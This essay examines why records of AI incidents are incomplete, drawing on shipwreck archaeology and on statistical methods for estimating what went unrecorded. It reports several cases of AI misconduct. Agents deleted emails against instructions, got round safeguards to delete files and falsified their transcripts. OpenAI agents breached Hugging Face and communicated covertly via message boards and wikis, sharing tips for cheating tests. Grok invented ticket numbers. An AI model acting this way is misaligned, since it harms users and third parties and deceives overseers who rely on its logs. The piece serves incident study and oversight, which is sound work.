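The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They pointed out that the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information for money, and that the deal did not limit what a buyer could do with the data. The buyer would not have to honour deletion requests either, as Duncan (2026) explains for Oregon's justice department in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. An earlier draft of the sale contract had left out all nine conditions most of the same states had asked for, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale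 contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

Character.AI announced the winning bidder on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm set up less than three weeks earlier, had offered more than $32 million for the platform. Character.AI said that it was not selling to a data broker and that chat histories would move with the platform so that users could keep reading them. Accounts of users under 18, and the associated data, would not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

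The statement leaves open whether Character.AI will delete the minors' chats or keep them for litigation. Earlier in 2026, the company settled lawsuits from families over the deaths and abuse of children, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in Futurism. The settlements removed one reason to keep the chats. Other claims or government investigations could provide another, but somebody would have to pay for secure storage after the company sold its platform.

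The exclusion may also miss some of the children it is meant to protect. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could be treated as an adult in the sale, unless Character.AI had worked out their real age. Someone who used the service at 16 and has since turned 18 may no longer count as a minor. In both cases, the buyer would probably get the chats.

If the company deletes the minors' chats, researchers will lose evidence that the platform is unlikely to produce again. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Privacy is still a strong argument for deletion, because the chats contain children's accounts of their sexual experiences and suicidal thoughts. The court could reduce the loss by having an independent expert first count the flagged conversations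 and describe the main kinds of failure, without publishing the chats.

### Transcripts that users post themselves

Many people publish their own conversations with AI systems, as screenshots or through links that the chatbot creates. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, used such posts to look for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. Its study, *Scheming in the wild*, covers posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

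The researchers found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the 94.6% that seemed irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of each post's evidence from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

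Most of the 183,420 posts, which the study's summary calls transcripts, contain no good evidence of scheming. The 698 incidents are also a mixed group, because the researchers included behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to what the user wanted. Of these incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent offered a change to widely used software and, when its volunteer maintainer refused, published a blog post attacking him.

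Most of the other incidents were less dramatic. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in the study.

The researchers checked the model's scores against two experts' ratings of 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate that would matter here. If the model had wrongly passed just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

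Some of the evidence may also be false. According to the study, anyone can fake a screenshot, though not a conversation shared through a chatbot's own link. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and doubtful claims, and to treat uncertain cases as ordinary errors. They accept that some false reports probably remain.

### A fivefold rise in posted incidents

The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of posts.

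| | 12 October–12 November | 9 February–12 March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The difference between 65 and 319 is too large to plausibly be chance. General growth in complaints about AI can't plausibly explain it either, because the share of screened posts with credible evidence also roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. But these comparisons can't distinguish a change in how AI systems behave from a change in what people post about them.

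Suppose 6,500 such incidents happened in each of the two periods. If users posted good evidence of 1% of them in the autumn and 4.9% in the late winter, the study would have found 65 and then 319, even though the systems had not changed. If people also used agents three times as much in the second period, with the same rate of misbehaviour, there would be 19,500 incidents, and the share that users posted would only have to rise from 1% to about 1.6% to produce the same counts.

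Posting habits could easily have changed this much in five months. After a case becomes famous, other users have a reason to look for similar behaviour and a name for it. Coding agents also display the commands they run, so a user whose files have disappeared can take a screenshot of the command responsible. As people moved from chatbots to agents, their complaints may have come with better evidence, and a scoring system that rewards evidence would have passed more of them. The first screening would not correct for this, because both vague and well-documented complaints can pass it.

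The researchers acknowledge that more use of agents or different reporting habits could explain the rise. They also list the agents and models released during the period, including OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents that came out in November 2025. The study has no figures for how many tasks agents carried out, so it cannot show whether they misbehaved more often per task.

The posts also come from a narrow group. X attracts many technology workers, and most of the harm in the study involved code, data or software. Employees who see an agent misbehave at work may not be allowed to publish the transcript. Court cases such as those of Raine and Adams have almost the opposite bias, because they involve private conversations that ended in a death. A reader who knew AI only from X or only from these lawsuits would worry mainly about deleted files in the first case and about suicide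 and delusion in the second.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are unlikely to appear on X however many people post, because users can report only what they notice on the screen. The researchers found no clear case of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached its answer, and suggested that users would struggle to notice one.

AI companies could find out how much of the rise was real by choosing one behaviour that leaves clear traces, such as an agent finding another way to delete files after a safeguard had blocked it, and counting how often it occurred per 10,000 agent sessions between October and March. If that rate stayed level while posts about the behaviour increased fivefold, the increase in posts came from heavier use and changing habits. The companies would need to have kept transcripts or logs for those months, and the count would leave out customers whose data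 they had agreed not to store.

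## Where wrecks and AI incidents are alike and where they differ

Three of the cases so far come from the seabed and four from AI. In all seven, evidence disappears during the event, through decay, when people remove it, and on the way to discovery and publication. The table gives an example of each kind of loss.

| Case | Loss at the event | Decay | Removal by people | Discovery and publication |
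|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kennemerland* | Buoyant cargo floated away | The hull rotted and most iron corroded | Salvors took coin chests | Divers found the site in 1971 |
| Roman wrecks | Some ships probably scattered completely | Grain, cloth and barrels rotted | Looters raided some sites | Most finds come from popular diving coasts |
| Ships known from archives | Some storms left no witnesses | Unknown for 524 Spanish ships | Salvors took most of three Dutch warships | Remains are known for 23% of the Spanish ships |
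| AI incident databases | Nobody linked the harm to AI | Transcripts expire before anyone complains | Companies withhold details | Journalists pick newsworthy cases |
| Anthropic's transcripts | Contractor platforms recorded no safety flags | None known | Anthropic redacted one incident entirely | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| Hugging Face breach | Transcripts lacked times for single actions | Machine resets lost parts of some transcripts | Staff wiped a message board | Two companies found the same credentials |
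| Recovered chats | Some users chose temporary chats | Routine deletion, which a court paused for four months | Users delete chats | Families sue and users post screenshots |

The comparison is weakest for decay. *Preserving a layered history of the Western Wadden Sea*, a study of wrecks in Dutch tidal waters, covers mechanical, biological, chemical and human threats, but only the human ones are very relevant to AI records. There is still plenty to compare, because people did much of the damage to the *Kennemerland* and nearly all of it in the Java Sea.

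### Conspicuous cargo and newsworthy harm

People are more likely to notice conspicuous wrecks and AI incidents, and more of the evidence around them can survive. A mound of wine jars attracts divers, just as a chatbot that tells a student to die attracts journalists. The jars also protect the planks beneath them, and in 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for longer if it had detected a violation.

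The likeness does not hold over time, because a mound of jars is as visible now as it was in 1950, while journalists' interests can change within a year. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbots that had responded badly to people at risk of self-harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of such responses rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Most of the increase in entries was extra coverage, since the individual cases rose only from one to three after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates.

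### What salvors take

Salvors and lawyers both take what is valuable to them, but with opposite effects on the record. Salvors remove objects, so the site of the *Kennemerland* has fewer coins than the ship carried. Damaging chats, however, make up a larger share of the chats in court files than of those on ChatGPT, because lawyers copy them into the files. Someone who studies chatbots through lawsuits therefore sees a sample chosen for its value to lawyers, much like an archaeologist who has seen only what salvors sold.

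Copying has the big advantage of leaving the original in place. The stamped ingot stolen from the Shetland Museum can't be weighed now, but any number of people can study the transcript Anthropic has published of its Mythos 5 incident. A copy is only as accurate as its original, though, and some agents in the Hugging Face breach had falsified their transcripts. The nearest parallel is in the Spanish archives, which hold cargo declarations that merchants left goods off.

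### One discovery leads to another

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to run its own search, and Anthropic then encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that, beyond the original breach, the agents had reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as well as a user's account on another service.

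In September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis as another message board. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes thousands of messages over several weeks and early hints that many more wikis were involved. The agents were sharing tips on cheating in their tests, according to Fortune (2026). Like a wreck in shallow water, the messages were in public view, so people outside OpenAI could find them without its permission.

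A search based on one discovery tends to find more of the same. Anthropic looked for tests that should have had no internet access. It explains that in the incident the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given the model access. A search for failed isolation from the internet could have missed that incident even if Anthropic had held the transcript.

Such searches also bunch disclosures together. Anthropic's four incidents date back to January, but all of them became public between 30 July and 9 September, when Anthropic disclosed the January one. Archaeologists avoid this problem by plotting wrecks by when the ship sank, not when divers found it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its automated monitor, is dated 1 September, but it places the incidents between April and July.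 A chart of entries by date would therefore partly show when people searched for incidents.

### Decay, deletion and withholding

Gradual decay and scheduled deletion leave different records even if evidence lasts equally long on average. Suppose the average is 30 days. With decay at a constant rate, the share left after t days is e^(−t/30), which is 72% after 10 days, 14% after 60 and 5% after 90. If a company instead deletes everything at 30 days, all of it remains until then and none afterwards.

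Decay therefore leaves a few old objects, and their condition can show what happened to the rest. At Duart Point, the bottom 12 centimetres of the binnacle showed how deep an object had to lie to escape the moving sediment. A transcript stays complete until the company deletes it, and deletion may leave no damaged remains to study. But the company knows its exact retention period, and if it publishes that period, outsiders can work out which months are missing, whereas archaeologists have to estimate how fast a wreck decayed.

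Every ship that sinks leaves something on the seabed, at least for a while, but some AI conversations are never stored because the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who qualifies for these agreements and storing logs for longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

A withheld transcript still exists, so it is more like a buried wreck than a destroyed one. About five years after recreational divers spotted a wreck off the Dutch island of Texel, the sand shifted and exposed more of the ship, according to Archaeology Magazine's *An Elegant Enigma*. A court order can similarly expose a withheld transcript. But a company, unlike sand, may have reasons to hide the embarrassing parts first.

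Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's account of the breach left out the prompt it had given the agents. Hugging Face, the victim, had already published a shorter account with code and evidence from its own systems. There is no such second account of Anthropic's incidents, because the organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. The AI Incident Database's sources for that case include Anthropic's posts and a Washington Post story based on its disclosure.

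Outsiders can also mistake withheld records for destroyed ones. According to the timeline that Willison drew up from a talk by OpenAI staff, the company deleted the agents' first messages. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that staff had kept the server's storage, so the messages may still exist unpublished.

### Rules that change within months

The physics and biology that break down wrecks stay the same over time, so Muckelroy could compare ships that sank centuries apart. Shipworm eats timber today much as it did in 1664, although conditions at a wreck can change overnight, as they did in the 1993 storm at Duart Point. The processes that remove AI records lack this stability. The court order that paused some of OpenAI's deletions lasted only about four months, and the EU has already postponed its rules on keeping logs. Anyone who measured how well AI records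 survived in one year would have to check whether the result still held the next.

People can also change these rules for the better. *The Kennemeland, then and now; managing high value wreck sites* (McElvogue, 2013) calls the *Kennemerland* a key site in the development of Britain's Protection of Wrecks Act 1973. The Act protects a historic wreck only after someone has found it and the government has designated the site. An AI company can keep all its transcripts for longer, which protects evidence of incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

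### The case for epidemiology and aviation

A critic might ask why we should study wrecks at all if people decide what survives of AI incidents. A hull's survival depends on physical conditions at sea, whereas a regulator can persuade or compel a company to file a report. Epidemiology and aviation safety both have long experience of getting people to report.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* draws on epidemiology, comparing AI systems to pathogens because both affect populations of unknown size, and in both cases exposure is hard to measure and reporting is uneven. Epidemiologists therefore define cases precisely and separate exposure from the rate of harm. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The share with a poor response fell from about 60% to 33%,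 so chatbots became safer per conversation even though the number of poor responses grew. Parker couldn't calculate a similar rate for Roman shipwrecks because nobody had counted the voyages.

Ezell and colleagues describe a system from aviation that sorts the causes of accidents into four levels: the organisation, its supervision, the conditions people were working in, and the unsafe act itself. Applied to AI incidents, it could keep an investigation from ending at the model's mistake when the company had also ignored a warning.

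Both fields are better guides than archaeology to getting people to report, but they are less helpful when the evidence behind a report is gone. A plane crash is hard to miss, and airliners carry recorders built to survive one. AI users often have to rely on whatever the company has kept. OpenAI's users can include a conversation's ID when they report a problem, which lets staff find the logs if they still exist.

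As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 harms take 90 days on average to come to light, people then report 10% of them, and the company deletes transcripts after 30 days. By the formula for retention periods, about 28 of the 100 reports would have a transcript behind them. Doubling the number of reports would raise that to 57, while keeping transcripts for 180 days would raise it to 86 without any extra reports. At least for harms that surface slowly, keeping transcripts longer could therefore produce more reports backed by transcripts than a campaign to encourage reporting.

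Archaeologists also pay close attention to where people have searched. Epidemiologists have to account for search effort too, since more testing finds more cases. Parker's map is a good model for AI records because it showed the squares without a known wreck as well as those with one. Anthropic gave similar information when it disclosed how many transcripts it had searched and how many it had flagged. The entries in a public incident database, however, don't show which countries' newspapers nobody checked.

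Concealment also weakens the epidemiological approach. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't declare what they are doing, and failed attacks go unreported. Archaeologists discovered probable smuggling on the *Kennemerland* by comparing the ship's documents with goods on the seabed. For AI, the equivalent is to compare records from parties with different interests, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they found the same credentials.

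### Matching the stages

The six stages on the way to a public database need different models.

| Stage | Closest process for wrecks | More useful model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | Epidemiology |
| Attribution | Working out which ship an object came from | Aviation safety |
| Recording | Decay, when deletion is automatic | Wreck studies |
| Disclosure | Salvage | Aviation safety |
| Capture | Divers' choice of where to search | Wreck studies |
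| Scope | Deciding whether a scatter of jars is a wreck | Epidemiology |

Automatic deletion is most like natural decay. Disclosure resembles salvage, because people with their own purposes choose what to recover or release. The staff who wiped OpenAI's message board were more like a crew clearing a wreck from a shipping lane, who want to remove a hazard and may destroy evidence in the process.

Detecting an AI incident has no real counterpart in shipwrecks, because the people aboard a sinking ship know that it is sinking. But someone unfairly rejected by a credit-scoring model may never know that anything went wrong. Stored transcripts can sometimes reveal what victims miss, as they did when Anthropic found attacks that the victims hadn't noticed. They would help less with the credit-scoring model, because each refusal can look reasonable and the pattern appears only when someone compares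 thousands of them.

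## Five ways to correct an incomplete record

Most people who study AI incidents have only a partial list of events and must infer what happened from it. Statisticians, archaeologists and economists have developed methods for this. All but one of these methods need information from outside the list, such as how likely an event was to get onto it. The other method does without that information, so it gives a very wide range of possible answers.

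### Dividing by the chance of being recorded

The simplest correction is

N = n ÷ p

where n is the number of recorded events, p is the chance that an event gets recorded, and N is the estimated total. It requires a value of p measured on the same kind of event. Archives supplied one for Spanish ships.

Fraud is one of the few AI-linked harms whose reporting rate has been measured. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites surveys showing that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing 62,000 by 0.048 gives about 1.3 million victims.

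The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfakes were common. They also cover complaints to any government body, and the FBI receives only some of those, so the true total could be higher. The count of complaints is just as doubtful, because nobody knows how many of the 62,000 cases involved AI. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, and counting only those would give an estimate of about 92,000 victims, but people deceived by a deepfake may not realise it was fake.

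If p could be anything from 1.5% to 15%, the 62,000 complaints would represent between 410,000 and 4.1 million victims. A tenfold range in p always produces a tenfold range in N, even if n is exact.

It is better to report the range of possible totals than a single total based on a middle value for p. Suppose a database has 60 entries and p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Dividing 60 by the average, 5%, gives 1,200 events, but the two possible totals are 6,000 and about 670, which average about 3,300.

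An empty record needs different treatment, because dividing zero by the recording rate always gives zero. If each event has a 1% chance of being recorded, 100 events would leave an empty record 37% of the time (0.99^100), and 300 events would do so about 5% of the time. An empty record is therefore fair evidence that there were fewer than 300 events, but poor evidence that there were fewer than 100.

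The chance that an event is recorded can also change over time. *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* models this chance for volcanic eruptions over the past thousand years as a line that can bend at several dates, and treats most of those dates as uncertain. Public AI incident databases probably need a similar model, since their editors, software and sources keep changing.

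For most AI harms, nobody has measured p. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. They were right to decline for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in the United States, because there is so little data. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody has a full count of theirs or knows how many searches lead to a wrongful arrest.

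### A survival curve from volcanoes

Archaeologists often use the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to population, because more people leave more charcoal and bone. But older material has had more time to disappear, so a population that stayed the same size would seem to have grown. A survival curve corrects for this by giving each age its own value of p.

Todd Surovell and colleagues published the best-known curve in 2009. They used volcanoes because, as Wolff et al. (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, explain, an eruption can leave ash on land and sulfate in polar ice. Erosion and burial remove or hide deposits on land but don't affect the layers in the ice. Surovell's team compared dated volcanic deposits on land with eruptions recorded in ice cores, and treated the difference as a measure of loss. Their curve is

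n(t) = 5.726442 × 10⁶ × (t + 2176.4)^−1.3925309

where t is the age in years and n(t) is the relative number of deposits expected to survive. The same constants appear in rcarbon's *transformSPD*, a software function that corrects a series of dates by dividing it by this curve.

The formula gives about 76.1 for an age of 1,000 years and 11.7 for 10,000 years. If people had created sites at a constant rate, archaeologists should expect about 6.5 times as many from 1,000 years ago as from 10,000 years ago. Suppose a region has 60 sites of the younger age and 20 of the older. Multiplying the older count by 6.5 gives 130, so activity fell by more than half, although the raw counts suggest it tripled.

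The curve corrects only the proportions between periods. The first constant, 5.7 million, cancels out in any comparison of two ages, and the corrected figure of 130 is not an estimate of how many sites people built.

The rate of loss falls with age, from about 0.044% a year at 1,000 years to 0.011% at 10,000. According to a guide to the software package *ADMUR*, this is because material is most exposed when it first reaches the ground, and whatever survives gradually becomes better protected. The carved cherub at Duart Point lasted so well because sand covered it early.

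### How well the curve holds up

Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, tested the curve on a separate set of dates from deposits that did not come from volcanoes. After correction of a misprint, their equation is

n(t) = 8589.83 × (t + 1020.62)^−1.198

This gives a ratio of 7.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 years, compared with 6.5 for the original. In the example above, the older group would become 152 instead of 130, and the conclusion would be the same. The two curves are closer over longer periods, with ratios of about 26 and 25 between 1,000 and 30,000 years.

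The constants are less certain than the shapes of the curves. *ADMUR* refitted both sets of dates and got similar-looking curves with significantly different constants, because a change in one constant can largely make up for a change in the other. It also points out that the original studies gave no confidence intervals. An exponent with seven decimal places suggests much more precision than the data can support.

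The new test also had no ice core to compare with, since only volcanoes leave sulfate in the ice, so it had to assume that the deposits formed at a fairly steady rate. Volcanic eruptions did not occur at a steady rate. *Record of Volcanism Since 7000 B.C. from the GISP2 Greenland Ice Core* found three times as many very large sulfate deposits from 5000–7000 BC as from the last two thousand years. Someone with only the deposits on land could easily have missed this, because older deposits are more likely to have disappeared.

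The most serious criticism is that the rate of loss varies from place to place. A river valley that floods every few years destroys or buries sites much faster than a stable plateau. In *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, Contreras and Codding (2023) simulated archaeological records using the ages of landforms in the Coso Basin, in the western United States. Corrections built from the local landforms were more accurate than the global curve or no correction. Surovell's team had called the curve a first approximation, but many later researchers applied it without showing that it suited their region.

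The curve may not suit every material either. In *Spatio-temporal variation in the preservation of ancient faunal remains*, Surovell and Pelton warn that bone may disappear faster than the sediments the curve is based on. A researcher who used the curve to correct the dates of extinct animals could then underestimate how many lived in the earliest periods.

Some researchers deal with these doubts by doing the analysis twice, once with corrected dates and once with uncorrected dates. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* and *Climate and demography drive 7000 years of dietary change* both do this. If the conclusion is the same either way, the choice of curve matters much less.

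Another approach, comparing the shape of the record with the curve, is easier to misread. *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* compared its dates from 1800–800 BC with the curve, found very different shapes and concluded that loss had not significantly affected the data. But the different shapes show only that loss can't explain the whole pattern. The curve rises by only about 30% over that period, and larger changes in population could hide a loss of that size.

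### An ice core for AI

A survival curve for AI incidents would need a second trace of the same events that outlasts transcripts and reports. Records of how many people used a system would last, but they measure exposure, not harm.

If a company kept a daily count of safety flags after deleting the conversations, researchers could calculate what share of flagged conversations of each age still existed. The counts would not cover harms that the filters missed or periods when the filters were off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

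The best existing list for checking the completeness of public incident databases covers only self-driving vehicles. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports of such crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. A researcher could merge multiple reports of the same crash, look for each crash in the databases, and calculate the share they include each year. The researcher could infer little about chatbot incidents from the result, because a damaged car is much harder to overlook than a bad conversation.

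Age affects public databases differently from archaeological sites. Once an incident is in a database it usually stays there, but recent incidents may not have been added yet. Mengesha and colleagues' software for searching the databases therefore leaves out the most recent three months.

Suppose that half of all eventual reports arrive within three months and 80% within a year. A database has 60 incidents from a month that ended a year ago and 40 from a month that ended three months ago, so incidents seem to have fallen by a third. Dividing 60 by 0.8 and 40 by 0.5 gives 75 and 80, so incidents rose slightly. This correction is practical because a database's editors can measure its reporting delays. It fails if the delays change, for example when an editor searches back through several years of local newspapers, and it covers only incidents that somebody eventually reports.

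### Capture–recapture

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same reasoning works with two lists of incidents. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman published a version suited to small numbers:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

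Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of events on both. The added 1s reduce bias in small samples and keep the estimate finite when the lists share no events.

The method requires both lists to cover the same kind of event in the same place and period, and it must be possible to tell when two entries describe the same event. Being on one list must not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. Every event should also have a similar chance of being included in at least one particular list.

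Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database, and three in the OECD's monitor. The overlaps in this table are illustrative.

| Cases on both lists | Different cases known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 0 | 9 | 27 |

With lists this short, one or two matching errors can double the estimate. The usual formula for the standard error gives about 5 for the estimate of 13 and exactly zero for the estimate of 6. That zero results from the arithmetic and is not evidence that the six known cases were the only ones.

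A larger problem is that both databases rely heavily on news stories, so they tend to include the same nationally reported cases and miss those that no journalist covers. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Suppose 20 of 100 cases receive wide press coverage. Each of two databases records half of those 20 and 2.5% of the other 80, so each has 12 entries. About five cases will be in both databases. Chapman's formula then gives 13 × 13 ÷ 6 − 1, or about 27 cases instead of 100, because the estimate mostly reflects the cases with wide press coverage.

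Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. A list of posts on X about coding agents and a list of lawsuits over suicides would share hardly any events, because they come from such different situations. The ideal second list covers the same harms, collected in another way.

Insurance claims could provide another list of incidents that harm businesses, since a company can make a claim whether or not the press covers the incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private information from policyholders. The database would have to record every source that reported each incident, because merging the lists and deleting duplicates would remove the overlap that capture–recapture needs. Insurers would also have to identify which claims involved AI. Most of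 the risk from AI agents currently falls under general policies that don't mention AI, so a claims handler may have no reason to record that AI was involved.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts look like a better case for this method. The first search found three incidents. The second, much larger search found those three and one more, which staff had already come across in August. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of (3 + 1)(4 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) − 1 = 4, so by this estimate no incidents are missing.

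The searches weren't independent, though. Anthropic designed the second one knowing about all four incidents and what they had in common. Both searches also relied on AI models to read transcripts, so a write-up of an incident that misled one model could have misled another.

We can instead estimate the first search's recall, the share of incidents it found. It found three of the four known incidents, or 75%, but with so few incidents the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 99%. At 19%, three finds would suggest about 15 incidents in total. The second search makes such a high total less likely because it found nothing else as serious. But it may also have missed incidents, since finding all four known ones is compatible with a recall as low as 40%.

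Anthropic could measure recall much better by adding 50 realistic artificial incidents to the archive without telling the people or models running the search. If the searchers found 45, estimated recall would be 90%, with an interval of about 78% to 97%. The artificial incidents would have to vary as much as real ones and include some in which the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic should also put some in every batch of transcripts, since the first search missed a whole batch.

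Comparing two transcript searches cannot reveal events that have no transcript, such as a conversation the company never stored. In the Hugging Face investigation, the METR and Redwood team could detect missing transcripts because it also had the agents' message board.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what data can establish without assuming anything about the missing part. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of n entries has some feature. The sources confirm it for k entries and are silent on u. Then

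lowest possible share = k ÷ n

highest possible share = (k + u) ÷ n

The first line holds if none of the silent entries has the feature, and the second holds if all of them do. They differ by u ÷ n.

In the registry of AI agent incidents compiled by Kumar and colleagues, the sources for 390 of the 487 entries did not describe how safeguards had performed. Suppose that 60 of the other 97 entries describe a safeguard that failed. A researcher who ignored the 390 entries would report a failure rate of 62%. The registry would establish only that the rate among its entries lies between 12%, if safeguards failed in none of the 390, and 92%, if they failed in all of them. The gap between these bounds, 80 percentage points, is the share of entries with missing information (390 ÷ 487).

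The bounds are more useful when less data is missing. Of the 150 Spanish ships with published details, 47 were lost to unknown causes, and weather's share is between 67% and 99%. Even at the lower figure, weather sank most of them.

A researcher can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. In the agent example, journalists may be more likely to mention a safeguard when it failed. This would support assuming that failures are no more common among entries that don't mention a safeguard than among those that do. Under that assumption, the upper bound falls from 92% to 62%. Readers who reject it can use the wider range.

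Bounds also help expose claims that rest on selected cases. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, include Manski's bounds among the methods for testing their risk model on incident databases. The model multiplies the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then work backwards from the actual loss to a 98% chance of failure each time the firm deployed software.

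That figure can't be right as an estimate of how often such deployments fail. Knight Capital is famous because its software failed, and the calculation leaves out every deployment that went well. Without a count of those, the example shows only that failure was possible.

This method requires almost nothing of the data, so AI records always qualify, but the range it produces may be too wide to use. The range of 12% to 92% also applies only to incidents in the registry. If the registry contained a tenth of all agent incidents, the 97 informative entries would be 2% of the total, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds would widen from 80 to 98 percentage points.

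### Comparing trends

Someone who can't estimate a total may still be able to tell whether it is rising. For two periods,

n2 ÷ n1 = (N2 ÷ N1) × (p2 ÷ p1)

If completeness is the same in both periods, whether 1% or 50%, the last term equals 1 and the record shows the true change. But a doubling of reporting looks the same as a doubling of harm, and if harm halves while reporting doubles, the record doesn't change.

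False entries don't cancel out in this way. If a database gains 50 false entries every year while genuine ones rise from 50 to 100 a year, the annual total rises from 100 to 150, so a doubling of genuine entries looks like a 50% increase.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than counts because stable biases cancel out, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. Their figures for self-driving vehicles support this. Between 2024 and 2025, reported crashes rose by a factor of 1.9, while their estimate of the distance driven rose by a factor of 3.3, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles.

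The distance for 2025 is the weakest part of this calculation. It depends on the share of the industry's driving done by Waymo, the largest operator, and the researchers averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. The rate falls with either estimate, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% and about 7.5 using 68%. For a change in reporting to explain the whole fall, companies would have had to leave out about 42% of the crashes they would have reported a year earlier. That seems unlikely under a legal duty to report, though a change in the rules could have had some effect.

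The claim does less well for chatbots and self-harm.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases, AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

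Every measure rises, but by very different amounts. The software also estimated how many instances of harm the entries in the AI Incident Database described, and its estimate went from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two general entries. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The software and its instructions were the same for both years, but what journalists wrote about had changed, so a fixed method of measurement wasn't enough to make the two years comparable.

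The individual cases are a better guide, but there were only two in one year and six in the next. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall by half to a thirtyfold rise. Taken at face value, the cases also conflict with the researchers' main conclusion. Relevant conversations and individual cases both roughly tripled, so serious harm per conversation stayed about the same, even though the share of conversations with a poor response fell by almost half. Lawsuits may have made families and journalists more likely to identify a chatbot's role, or the remaining poor responses may have done more damage, but the databases can't show which explanation is right.

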